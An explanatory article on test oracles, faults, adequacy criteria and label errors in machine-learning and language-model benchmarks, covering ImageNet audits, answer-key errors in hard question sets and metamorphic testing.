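# Test oracles, failures and test adequacy for machine-learning systems

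## What is a test, and what changes when the program is learned from data?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking its behaviour against what it is supposed to do. It helps programmers find defects and gives some grounds for trusting the program in use. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, the outline of a reference work for software engineers, lists among the fundamentals of testing the difference between faults and failures, the criteria for selecting tests and judging them adequate, and the "oracle problem" of telling a correct output from an incorrect one. Engineers have workable answers on these points for much ordinary software. It is less clear that those answers work for systems that learn from data, such as image classifiers and the language models that now write code and operate other programs.

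### The parts of a test

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a small function that applies this rule to show the four parts of any test: the input, such as 1900; the system under test, here the function; its output, true or false; and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is acceptable. To reject "true" for 1900, the oracle needs a source that implies 1900 was not a leap year. The calendar rule is such a source, and the function is easy to test because the rule fits in one sentence. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

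Suppose the programmer forgot the century rule and wrote a function that only checks whether the year divides by 4. The missing condition is a fault, meaning a defect in the program. If somebody enters 1900 and gets "true", that is a failure, meaning observed behaviour that does not meet the requirement. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues place an "error" between the two, defining it as a part of the system's internal or external state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never reach the external state, and a fault that causes no error is dormant. The missing condition would stay dormant for every year from 1901 to 2099, because 2000 is a leap year under both the full rule and the shortened one.

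Tests can therefore reveal failures, but programmers have to remove the faults that cause them. SWEBOK's *Software Testing* makes this distinction but concedes that the cause of a failure cannot always be identified. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a program follows its specification exactly but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers, defines a failure as an event in which a system does not perform a required function "within specified limits", so someone has to set those limits before anyone can count failures.

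A test adequacy criterion is a rule or measure for deciding whether a set of tests is thorough enough. The most familiar one is code coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or paths that the tests execute. *SWEBOK v4*, the 2024 edition of the same guide, defines 100% branch coverage as running every branch at least once. If the faulty leap-year function consists of a single statement, one test with the input 2024 gives 100% statement coverage, and the function passes. Coverage measures only which of the existing code ran, so it doesn't show whether necessary code is missing.

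Mutation testing measures more directly how well tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on the original and on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if its result on the mutant differs from its result on the original. For example, one mutant of the correct leap-year function changes 400 to 300. The mutant survives tests with 2024 and 1900, which give the same results as before, but a test with 2000 kills it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Its value as a measure depends on an assumption called the coupling effect, that tests able to catch small syntactic changes will also catch the more complex faults that programmers make.

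### Programs that nobody wrote

A machine-learning system gets its decision rule from examples. To build a program that sorts photographs of skin lesions into harmless and suspicious, developers collect photographs and ask dermatologists to record an answer, called the label, for each one. They feed most of the labelled photographs, the training data, to a learning program, which adjusts the numerical settings of a mathematical function until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The adjusted function is the model, the part of the system that will sort new photographs. The developers keep the remaining photographs as test data, which they use to check the model on cases it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the model's output matches the label. If 9,300 of 10,000 test photographs match, the accuracy is 93%.

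Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) express the same idea in symbols in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. A true mapping *c* links cases to correct answers, and learning aims to find a model *h* that is close to *c*. The generalisation error, which is the expected rate of disagreement between *h* and *c* on any valid input, is what matters in use. The error on test data only estimates it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. Anyone can write down *c* for leap years, but for skin lesions the developers have only its values for some thousands of cases, and those values are only as reliable as the dermatologists' judgements.

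Terms such as "fault" and "code coverage" are harder to apply to a learned program. If a leap-year function gives one wrong answer, it has a fault, and a programmer can find the faulty line. A lesion classifier with 93% accuracy gives 700 wrong answers in 10,000. Its developers may have expected about that many, and people disagree about whether any single misprediction is a bug. Nor can a programmer trace the errors to one line. Zhang and colleagues locate the possible defects in the data, the learning program or the underlying software framework, and point out that low accuracy typically results from several of these together. Code coverage also loses most of its meaning, because a typical image network performs the same sequence of arithmetic on every photograph, so a single test runs nearly all the code. This is one reason researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage,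 the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates.

### What an oracle is, formally

The term "test oracle" goes back to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978), which examines when testing can prove a program correct and how often different testing strategies reveal errors in a collection of real programs. Both questions require someone who can recognise a wrong output. The definitions in general use today come from *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of 694 publications from 1978 to 2012.

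Barr and colleagues define a test in terms of stimuli and responses. A stimulus is anything that can change the observable behaviour of the system under test, including explicit inputs, configuration settings, database contents and resets. A response is anything a tester can observe, including running time and power consumption. A test is a sequence of stimuli and responses in which at least one response follows at least one stimulus. A test oracle *D* is a partial function from these sequences to true or false, which means that it need not have a verdict on every sequence. For example, an almanac covering 1900 to 2000 is a good oracle for the leap-year function within those years but has no verdict on 2100.

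A probabilistic oracle returns a number from 0 to 1 instead of the usual true or false. Barr and colleagues introduce it for cases where an oracle can efficiently offer only a probability that the behaviour is acceptable, or where the tester can tolerate some imprecision.

To say how good an oracle is, the survey needs something to compare it with, and for this it defines the ground truth *G*, an oracle that has a verdict on every test and is always right. Outside the most trivial cases nobody can know *G*. It serves as a fixed point for two definitions:

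- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*): whatever the oracle accepts is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*): whatever is correct, the oracle accepts.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses "incomplete" and "unsound" in the same sense and gives an example of each. In the first, the expected output is 1⅓ and the program prints 1.3334. The oracle rejects this result even though it is precise enough for the application, so the oracle is incomplete and the tester gets a false alarm. In the second, the oracle compares only some of the program's outputs with their expected values. It accepts a run in which a fault affects one of the other outputs, so it is unsound and the tester misses a failure.

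Neither property is much use without the other, since an oracle that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Barr and colleagues hold that oracles cannot in general be both, so testers have to choose which mistakes to tolerate.

The survey relaxes the definitions for probabilistic oracles. Roughly, the chance that the oracle accepts a behaviour must exceed one half by a definite margin exactly when the behaviour is correct. The tester can then run the oracle many times on the same case and take the majority verdict. If a judge gives independent verdicts, each with a 60% chance of being right about a given case, the majority of 101 verdicts is right about 98% of the time. If each verdict has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, because repetition averages out random error but doesn't correct a consistent bias.

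Barr and colleagues sorted the literature on test oracles into four groups by where the oracle comes from. The largest group (317 publications) covers oracles based on formal specifications. The second (245) covers oracles that testers derive from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. The third (76) covers implicit oracles, which catch behavior that would be wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. The remaining 56 publications deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle, so a person has to judge the output using informal expectations, norms and knowledge of the subject. Mughal and Bilal revised the classification for the era of language models and found only one source of authority with no counterpart in the older survey, which is what a language model has learned in training, with no outside document to support the verdict.

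### Why learned models have been called non-testable

Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) defines a program as non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if one exists in principle but would take extraordinary effort to use. A typical example is a program that people write to find an answer they don't already have.

Zhang and colleagues apply this directly to machine learning, where it fits closely. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* that people use machine learning where no analytical specification exists, because with one they would have written an algorithm instead of fitting a model. The lack of a specification that justifies building the system therefore also leaves the tester without the usual oracle.

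Still, "non-testable" covers different situations. The lesion classifier has an oracle for each individual case, because a doctor can take a biopsy, but there is no easy way to get the answer for every photograph. A model that predicts whether a patient will fall ill within five years also has an oracle, but the answer comes five years late. A request to summarise a contract has many good answers, and competent lawyers may disagree about whether a particular summary is one of them. Testers have also found ways around a missing answer, for instance by checking how outputs change when the input changes in a known way (metamorphic testing) or by comparing several systems on the same input (differential testing).

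A system may lack a well-defined oracle and still be deterministic, or the reverse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) holds that traditional testing assumes both deterministic behaviour and well-defined oracles, and that machine-learning systems violate both assumptions, which is too general. A trained image classifier will normally give the same output for the same photograph every time, because the randomness lies mostly in its training. A language model can produce many different texts from one prompt, because developers usually have it choose each next word partly at random.

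### Three sources of doubt about a verdict

A verdict on a learned system can be doubtful because the right answer is unknown or disputed, because the judge makes mistakes, or because the system's output varies. People often confuse these causes, and the notation of Barr and colleagues helps to distinguish them.

When the right answer is unknown, the problem is that nobody knows enough about *G*. For example, if two dermatologists read the same photograph differently and there is no biopsy, nobody can say what the ground truth is. When the answer is disputed, the problem is deeper, because the definition of *G* requires a single right answer. Barr and colleagues leave room for the view that correctness is ultimately a subjective human assessment. On that view, two assessors who disagree supply two ground truths, and a model can be correct by one and incorrect by the other.

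Judge error is a difference between *D* and *G*, and it can occur even when the right answer is beyond dispute. For example, someone may copy a label into the wrong row, or a script that compares answers may reject "1,000" because it expects "1000". Such mistakes tend to last. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of a benchmark for agents (language models that act through tools over many steps), explains that every test run uses the oracle without testing it, so the runs don't reveal the oracle's own faults.

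Variation in output is a property of the system under test. When the tester repeats a stimulus and gets a different response, the sequence submitted to *D* also differs, so the verdict can change from "accept" to "reject" even though *D* is correct both times. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for language-model agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", since the same query may produce different and equally acceptable responses. This description combines two facts, that outputs vary and that several outputs are acceptable, but either can be true without the other. An agent that answers an arithmetic question correctly on nine runs out of ten varies in its output, although the question has only one right answer.

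Randomness can also affect both the oracle and the model being tested. Jarma and colleagues took 17 properties that a well-known statistics textbook recommends checking in statistical models, turned each into an automatic oracle, and tried them on 59 models. Some of the oracles rely on random sampling, and so does the fitting of many of the models. The researchers call a test theoretically flaky if every run has some chance of passing and some chance of failing, and practically flaky if they observe both results on repeated runs with nothing changed. Fourteen of the 17 properties were theoretically flaky. In practice, the great majority of the tests gave stable results, which is encouraging, although a stable result can still be wrong. The flakiness that did appear seemed to depend more on the complexity of the model than on the property.

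The remedy depends on the kind of doubt. Suppose a language model summarises the same contract on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a second model gives Monday's summary a pass and Tuesday's a fail. If the tester resubmits Monday's summary and its grade changes, the grader is unstable. If its grade stays the same and only new summaries get different grades, the variation comes from the system under test. If both are stable and two lawyers still disagree about the grade, more runs will not help, and someone has to decide what the summary is for.

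### Why the number of tests does not settle the matter

Staats and colleagues showed that, even for small conventional programs, testers cannot deal with adequacy separately by first choosing a thorough set of inputs and then finding an oracle. They argued that earlier theory had mostly taken the oracle for granted, and that comparisons between sets of tests had come to depend on this unstated assumption.

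Their main example is a loop with two variables. On each pass the program copies a stored value, `temp`, to its output and then stores twice the new input in `temp`. According to the specification the output should equal the input from the pass before (and 0 on the first pass), so the doubling is a fault. Inputs are whole numbers from −49 to 50, a hundred in all. Staats and colleagues compare two ways of testing. One uses all hundred tests that run the loop once. The other uses a single, randomly chosen test that runs it twice. They then pair each with an oracle that checks only the output and with an oracle that checks `temp` as well. The probabilities of detecting the fault are these:

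| Tests | Oracle checks the output | Oracle checks the output and `temp` |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-pass tests | 0 | 1 |
| One random two-pass test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

The wrong value reaches the output only on a second pass. If the oracle checks only the output, a hundred short tests therefore cannot find the fault, while one longer test finds it unless its first input is 0, which doubling leaves unchanged. If the oracle also checks `temp`, the hundred short tests are certain to find the fault, while the longer test misses it in the one case in 10,000 where both inputs are 0. Changing only the oracle therefore reverses which set of tests is better at finding the fault.

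Which oracle is stronger can also depend on the test. In another example from the same paper, a program sets *x* to a wrong value if the input is true and sets *y* to a wrong value if it is false. An oracle that checks *x* is stronger for a test with the input true, and one that checks *y* is stronger for a test with the input false, so neither is better in general.

Staats and colleagues conclude that a criterion can cover the tests and the oracle together, and they restate mutation testing in this form. For a set of mutants *M*, a set of tests *TS* and an oracle *o*, testing is adequate if

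∀*m* ∈ *M*, ∃*t* ∈ *TS*: ¬*o*(*t*, *m*)

or in words, if for every mutant there is at least one test on which the oracle rejects it. A team can meet this requirement with a few simple tests and an oracle that inspects a great deal, or with a weak oracle and tests long enough to push every fault out to the visible output. If the oracle gets weaker, the tests may have to get better to make up for it. For a chatbot whose only oracle is a check for crashes, no quantity or variety of questions will expose a fluent false answer.

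These constructed examples prove that a ranking can reverse, but they do not show how often this happens in real projects. The theory's comparisons between oracles also assume that the oracles are complete, meaning that they never raise a false alarm. Staats and colleagues mention heuristic oracles that may be neither sound nor complete, such as those used in image processing, but exclude them because relating them to correctness would require probabilistic arguments. Much of the testing of learned systems depends on human labels and language-model judges, which are oracles of this kind.

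## Can labelled data serve as the oracle?

Labelled examples seem to provide an oracle for the system that learns from them, because the labels give the expected outputs. Liem and Panichella (2020) present this argument, and then answer it, in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*. In conventional development, the oracle can be written before or after the program, and by someone who had no part in the programming. In supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples, the oracle has to exist first because the program's behaviour is learned from it. One could argue that there is no oracle problem as long as developers train and evaluate within the dataset. Seca (2021) summarises this position in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* by saying that the data is the oracle in machine learning.

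Liem and Panichella reply that the problem returns for any input outside the dataset. The dataset behind a lesion classifier, for example, has no label for the photograph that a patient brings in tomorrow. The labels can also be wrong. Software can find and repair many errors of form, such as a badly encoded value, but finding errors of meaning usually takes human judgement. Such errors include an image that an annotator misread and a list of categories that does not suit the purpose. A model that matched such a dataset perfectly would score 100% while reproducing all of its errors.

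### Suspect labels in ImageNet

Liem and Panichella looked for such errors in ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the internet that crowd workers labelled. The standard benchmark version, from a 2012 competition, has 1,000 classes, more than 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, with one label per image. Many photographs show several objects, so researchers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose label is among the model's five most probable classes, as well as top-1 accuracy, which counts only the most probable class.

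The method adapts differential testing to look for faults in the labels instead of the models. Liem and Panichella treated four well-known image networks (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and ResNet101), each with a top-5 accuracy above 90%, as experts and looked for images whose label was in none of the networks' top five predictions. They found 2,269 such images among the 50,000 (4.5%).

To sort these images they used the entropy of each model's output,

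*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i*. Entropy is 0 if all the probability is on one class, 1 if it is split evenly between two, and about 10 if it is spread evenly over all 1,000. High entropy in all four models suggests that the image shows no clear object. In the most extreme case, labelled "kneepad", the routine step that crops every image to a fixed size had cut away the kneepad and left a white patch, so the label was right for the photograph and wrong for what the models received. Low entropy together with agreement suggests that something else in the picture is more prominent. For one image labelled "bucket", all four models answered "baseball" with a probability of 1.0.

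Some problems affected whole classes. For 18 of the 50 "velvet" images, no model had the label in its top five, probably because velvet is a material and seldom the object that stands out. Liem and Panichella also looked up the class names in WordNet, the lexical database behind ImageNet's categories, and found 11 pairs of synonyms, 6 pairs of homonyms and 2 pairs in which one thing is part of the other. The synonyms "laptop" and "notebook" were confused most often, with 114 cases across the four models. A tester who records each of these cases as a misprediction is mostly counting false alarms. However, the count of 11 synonym pairs probably overstates the problem, because the search also paired "cock" with "hammer", which in ImageNet are a bird and a tool.

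Giving each image one label also treats the classes as unrelated. Calling a miniature poodle a standard poodle counts as the same error as calling it a beer bottle, and when the label is "car", a model gets no credit for also recognising the wheels. Liem and Panichella conclude that in safety-critical uses, such as self-driving cars, a system with 100% top-1 accuracy on this benchmark should not exist, because it would treat ambiguous images as clear ones.

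### When agreement among models misleads

Liem and Panichella do not report what share of the 2,269 labels were wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this share for a larger group of models, using a later relabelling of the same 50,000 images. All 66 classifiers in one group, trained on ImageNet's labels, disagreed with the labels of 1,892 images. Among those for which the relabelling gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object that every model failed to recognise, which is the kind of image a benchmark builder would hope to find. Unanimous disagreement with a label is therefore good evidence that the label is wrong, but a tester who changed every such label would be wrong to change about four in ten.

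The proportion of wrong labels can be much higher in small question sets. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, reports a manual review of every multiple-choice exam question that at most one model got right. The review confirmed two wrong answers in the key of one exam. The other questions reviewed were hard, depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the models had not seen.

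Models can also agree with a label that is wrong. The four experts in the ImageNet study all learned from the same training labels, so their agreement is not independent evidence that a label is correct. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, describes how this keeps automatic methods from detecting label errors. Nobody had specified the boundaries between the document categories, so the same errors recur in the training, validation and test data. A model trained on this data learns the errors and predicts the wrong labels with confidence. The audit therefore needed human review to establish the error rate.

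### How many labels are wrong?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known audit, covering ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. For each dataset, the researchers obtained predictions from a model that had not been trained on the examples being checked, and used them to estimate how many labels were wrong. They then flagged that number of examples, starting with those where the predictions most strongly favoured another class. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five endorsed it.

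The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. On average the workers confirmed only 51% of the flagged labels as errors, so the automatic step would have been unreliable on its own. The 3.3% is a lower bound because the workers checked only the labels that the method flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each instead of the crowd workers' 5, they found problems in 16%. Northcutt and colleagues therefore raised their estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%.

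The relabelling that Guo used gives a figure in between. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators label the 50,000 images from scratch with the help of model suggestions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

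Much of the gap between 12% and 20% comes from different definitions of a label error. When both the given label and another one applied to an image, Northcutt's experts counted it as a label error, while Volkov and colleagues count the given label as correct. Without those images, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

A team that only wants to know the error rate in its own data needs to do much less work. One experiment in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) used 301,353 labelled words of news text. Checking a median of 281 labels was enough to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, which is sufficient to distinguish 1% from 10%. The estimate depends on the checkers being right.

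### Answer keys for language models

Recent audits have found higher error rates in the answer keys of the hardest question sets for language models than in the old image benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, checked the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. It found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, put the rate at 18% after its own check. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 of 99 reference answers incorrect or physically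 impossible.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the status of the other 689. Some repairs affected only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Most models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set; GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33% to 43%. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because the models' attempts influenced which questions the experts examined most closely.

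FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had expert peer review from the start. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After a subsequent human review, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI) put the share at 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. The benchmark had changed since 2024, so the figures do not cover exactly the same problems, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on a second expert review as a safeguard. If all those errors made the recorded answers wrong, a solver who made no mistakes would have scored about 58% on the old version. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026)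 reports that the best model reached 87% on the main set of the corrected version within the day.

Easier question sets have lower error rates. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) describes a check of seven English question sets in which two language models had to agree on each correction. The check found 221 errors in 4,308 answers (5.1%), and the rate ranged from 0.1% to 13.4% across the sets.

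Hard sets probably have high rates of wrong labels partly because some keep only questions that current models fail, and a model also "fails" when the key is wrong. Guo lists *Humanity's Last Exam* among the benchmarks built this way. In Guo's ImageNet experiments, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time a stricter filter halved the number of surviving images. Filtered sets don't always have more wrong labels, though. Guo estimates that about 10% of labels are wrong in ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a model misclassified them, which is no more than in ImageNet itself. After that filtering, people selected clear images of single objects.

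### Wrong labels and disputed labels

Volkov and colleagues found a photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper". The species looks almost identical to the sidewinder, so a vote among laypeople would not have settled which it was. The annotators traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which showed that the snake was a sidewinder and the label was wrong. The case of the bucket and the baseball is different because both objects may well be in the picture, and no further research will establish which is the single correct label.

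*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds both kinds of problem in language-model benchmarks. Some errors were carried over from an older question set into newer ones. Other questions have no stable best answer, because two options mean the same thing or because the answer depends on a convention. The balance between the two varies by subject. Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the mathematics answers invalid and most of the rest valid among the questions that failed the first check of *Humanity's Last Exam*. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not reach a verdict on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers.

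The line between the two kinds can itself be disputed. One exam question is about a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second accepts if both are the same model. The answer in the original key was slightly less than always, because of rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed this to "always", which is true of the algorithm, though the old answer may still describe what happens on a real machine.

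Relabelling does not remove such disagreements. Guo compared the relabelling of ImageNet by Volkov and colleagues with an earlier one and found that the two agreed on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right. The 14% on which they disagree is larger than the share of labels that Volkov and colleagues reject.

Dataset builders have three main ways of recording labels from several annotators. The most common is a majority vote, which gives one label per example. Voting does not remove a bias that the annotators share, just as repeated verdicts from a single judge do not remove that judge's bias. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for fine distinctions, one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

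Another option is to accept any of several answers. Volkov and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is in the image's set of labels or equivalent to one of them. A model is then not penalised for calling a laptop a "notebook", but the test is lenient. One photograph originally labelled "computer mouse" now has eight labels, so a model that answers "window shade" is marked correct. For a stricter test, they also crop images to regions that contain only one labelled object.

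A dataset can also keep every annotator's vote instead of a single label. CIFAR-10H, which Guo uses as a second test, has about 50 human votes for each test image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For 0.8% of the images, the most common vote differs from the CIFAR-10 label. The votes also show whether nearly everyone rejects a label or people are evenly divided. Researchers sometimes call such splits "human label variation" to avoid assuming they are noise. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) applies the idea to four datasets of street and everyday scenes. Each object has a "soft label" that combines several annotators' answers, with 11 additional answers for ambiguous cases. The builders had to correct for unsure annotators' known tendency to accept whatever the software proposes.

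Suppose that 60 of 100 people call a blurred animal a cat and 40 call it a dog. One model gives "cat" a probability of 95% and another gives it 60%. The models score the same if the label is the majority vote or if both answers are accepted. If they are scored against the distribution of votes, the second is perfect and the first is off by 35 percentage points. Whether that is the right result depends on why people disagreed. If the owner can confirm that the animal is a cat, the 40 people were mistaken and the first model is more useful. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, the split may be the best available description of the truth.

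### What label errors do to measured accuracy

Take a task with two classes, a model whose true accuracy is *a*, and labels that are wrong at a rate *e*, independently of the model's own errors. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

If 5% of the labels are wrong (*e* = 5%), a model with a true accuracy of 98% has a measured accuracy of 93.2%, and one with 96% has 91.4%. A perfect model has 95%. The better model still scores higher for any *e* below one half, but here the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8. If the tester knows *e*, solving for *a* recovers the true accuracy: (93.2 − 5)/0.9 = 98. With many classes, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, so the measured accuracy *m* is close to *a*(1 − *e*).

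Label errors distort the measured error rate more than the measured accuracy. The better model makes half as many mistakes as the other, but its measured error rate is only about a fifth lower (6.8% against 8.6%). In 1,000 examples it has 68 apparent mispredictions, of which 19 are real and 49 are correct answers to mislabelled examples. A developer who studies these cases to improve the model will spend most of the time on faults in the labels. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, only about one apparent misprediction in six would be a correct answer to a mislabelled example, so label errors matter more as models improve.

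*TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset of telephone speech, applies this reasoning to its own labels. It estimates that 97.1% of them are right, so a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.1%, far too low for this to matter. The estimate is based on one listener's verdicts on 197 clips, and three of those verdicts turned out to be wrong.

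The formula fails when label errors are systematic, because a model can learn them. The measured accuracy then depends on how often the model gives the true answer on the mislabelled examples. If that share is *r*, then in a two-class task

*m* − *a* = *e*(1 − 2*r*)

and a model that is right on fewer than half of the mislabelled examples scores higher than it deserves. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Model A is right on 931 of the 950 well-labelled examples and repeats 40 of the 50 label errors. Model B is right on 912 of the 950 and on all 50 mislabelled ones.

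| | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Model B | 91.2% | 96.2% |

The worse model scores almost six points higher, and a larger test set with the same labelling convention would only make the result look more certain.

Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in practice. On the ImageNet images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected, the network that ranked first of 34 by the original labels fell to 29th, and the smallest ResNet rose from last to first. The way these images were selected may explain part of the change, because the researchers had used a larger ResNet to propose the corrections. On the full validation set, the rankings hardly changed. The researchers estimated that the smallest ResNet would overtake the larger one if the share of correctable errors rose from about 3% to 9%.

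Rankings have held up in other audits too. The models that Zhai and colleagues tested kept their order on the revised exam, and Epoch AI reports similar rankings before and after the FrontierMath corrections. The risk is greater when the models compared were trained differently. Volkov and colleagues found that EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. More than a quarter of the apparent gap therefore came from the old labels and the rule that allowed only one answer per image.

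## Can a system be tested without knowing the right answer?

Labels cover only the inputs in a dataset, and some labels are wrong. A tester without a trustworthy label can still use a partial oracle, which detects some wrong behaviour without requiring the right answer. Suppose a program gives the shortest walk from A to B as 4 km and from B to A as 5 km. At least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell without measuring either route.

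### How metamorphic testing works

Metamorphic testing runs a system on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998. The rule that connects inputs and outputs is a metamorphic relation, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write as an implication:

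*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Whenever the inputs stand in the relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs of the system *f* should stand in the relation *R*ₒ. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the sine function, for which sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) at every *x*. Suppose a programmer means to compute the sine from its infinite series but stops after two terms, so that the program returns *x* − *x*³/6. A metamorphic test could run as follows:

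1. The tester picks a source input, say 1.2, and the program returns 0.912.
2. The transformation π − *x* turns this into a follow-up input of about 1.942, for which the program returns 0.722.
3. The relation requires equal outputs, apart from rounding. They differ by 0.19, so the oracle rejects the pair.

The tester didn't need to know that the sine of 1.2 is 0.932. The verdict doesn't show which output is wrong, and in this example both are. A program that returned twice the sine would pass this test at every *x*. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a valid relation is a complete oracle because a correct program never violates it, but it is usually unsound because an incorrect program may also satisfy it.

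Relations are attractive because they save effort. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that a tester writes a relation once and can then apply it to millions of generated inputs. A relation doesn't have to require equal outputs. For example, doubling every number in a list should double its standard deviation.

### Relations that test the learning program

In machine learning, this method can test both the program that learns and the model it produces. For the learning program, the relation may follow from the algorithm's mathematics. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) classified such relations by how they change the data. According to Zhang and colleagues, it introduced six transformations: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling the order of the data,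 reversing the order, removing some of the data and adding more.

The expected effect of a transformation depends on the algorithm. *k*-nearest neighbours classifies a new case by finding the *k* most similar training cases and taking their most common label. Shuffling the training rows doesn't change how similar the cases are, so the answer should stay the same unless there is a tie. A neural network that learns from a few rows at a time will usually end up with slightly different settings after a shuffle, but this doesn't indicate a fault.

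Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, applied eleven relations to Weka, a widely used machine-learning package. They first worked out which relations were necessary properties of each algorithm and which a user would merely expect to hold. The distinction matters because a relation that is merely expected can fail when the program has no fault. In one of their examples, the three nearest neighbours of a case have the labels 0, 1 and 2, and Weka breaks the tie by choosing the first label, 0. If the names 0 and 2 are swapped throughout the training data, the answer should become 2, but Weka again chooses 0 because it is still the first of the tied labels. This isn't a fault, since the algorithm doesn't prescribe how to break ties.

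Weka's version of *k*-nearest neighbours violated four of the expected relations and none of the necessary ones. Its version of Naive Bayes, which estimates the probability of each class by treating the attributes as independent, violated several necessary relations. One cause was rounding, and another was that Weka adds one to the count of every class. With eight training cases and six possible classes, a class that never occurs in the data gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%, instead of zero. Xie and colleagues treated this as a defect, but statisticians often add such a count on purpose, so whether it is a defect depends on which version of the algorithm Weka was supposed to implement.

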